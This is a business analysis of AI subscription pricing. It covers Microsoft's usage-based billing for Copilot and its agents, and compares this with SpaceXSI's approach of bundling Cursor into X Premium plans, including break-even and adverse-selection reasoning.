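In early December 2026, Microsoft began selling Copilot Business, its version for smaller companies, to customers without a Microsoft 365 subscription. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Business Now Sells Without Microsoft 365* gives the price as $18 per user per month in the first year and $21 after that. These sales may provide better evidence of whether companies think Copilot is worth paying for, since buyers get no Office plan with it.

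### Charging for agents

Light use of an assistant was cheap enough for Microsoft to include in a fixed price, but the use of agents was not. In June 2026, the company switched GitHub Copilot, its AI coding assistant and a competitor of Cursor, to usage-based billing. Growing use had been reducing profit margins, and Microsoft said margins improved during the quarter after the change.

Office software is also starting to carry usage charges. In July, Microsoft introduced them for Cowork, a Copilot agent. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, says the subscription covers everyday AI for every employee, while usage charges cover more valuable work by agents. Millward reports that the finance chief, Amy Hood, expects office customers to accept usage charges more slowly than programmers did.

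Starting on 1 December, Microsoft turned on usage-based billing by default for eligible services under Copilot Business. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the IT firms that manage these licences can set it to zero. As with the home plans, customers who do nothing can pay more, but here the extra charge is capped.

Copilot's costs have been manageable for Microsoft so far. The division that included Office had an operating margin of 58% between April and June, higher than a year earlier, even though heavier Copilot use slightly reduced its gross margin. Few companies have such a profitable product to help pay for their AI.

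### Raising the price or adding more for the same price

Microsoft and Google added AI to their existing customers' subscriptions and raised the price, whereas SpaceXSI left existing plans unchanged and offered its customers a new plan that combines several products for about the price of one.

A case like the Australian one is unlikely against SpaceXSI. Its old plans serve the same purpose as Microsoft's Classic, but X Premium and Cursor customers keep them by default, whereas Microsoft moved customers to the more expensive plan unless they acted. New customers see the price before they subscribe.

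The legal risk would return if SpaceXSI later closed the old plans and moved people to the new ones at renewal. Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* advises companies in that position to tell customers what is changing, what they will pay and whether they can keep the existing service without the additions.

SpaceXSI also had less room to raise prices than Microsoft did. People accepted Microsoft's increase partly because they needed Office. X subscribers who don't want to pay more for a checkmark can give it up and keep using X for free.

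SpaceXSI may have to serve more AI use without extra revenue, which is the drawback of its approach. Each UK customer who moved to the new Personal plan pays Microsoft £25 more a year, or about £2 a month, even if they never open Copilot. But an X Premium subscriber who switches to the Plus tier still pays $8 and can now also use Cursor. If all 4.4 million X Premium subscribers switched and each used an extra $2 of computing a month, it would cost SpaceXSI about $106 million a year.

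SpaceXSI can recover this loss if enough people upgrade to the $30 Premium tier. If each upgrade brings in $22 more a month and adds $8 in computing costs, the company gains $14, enough to cover a $2 loss on each of seven people who stay on Plus. One subscriber in eight would therefore have to upgrade for SpaceXSI to break even. These computing costs are illustrative, since SpaceXSI hasn't published its own.

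Letting customers choose also exposes SpaceXSI to adverse selection. Microsoft moved almost everyone, including people who ignore Copilot, but SpaceXSI's existing subscribers have to choose to switch. Those who expect to use AI the most have the most reason to switch, while light users may stay on their old plans.
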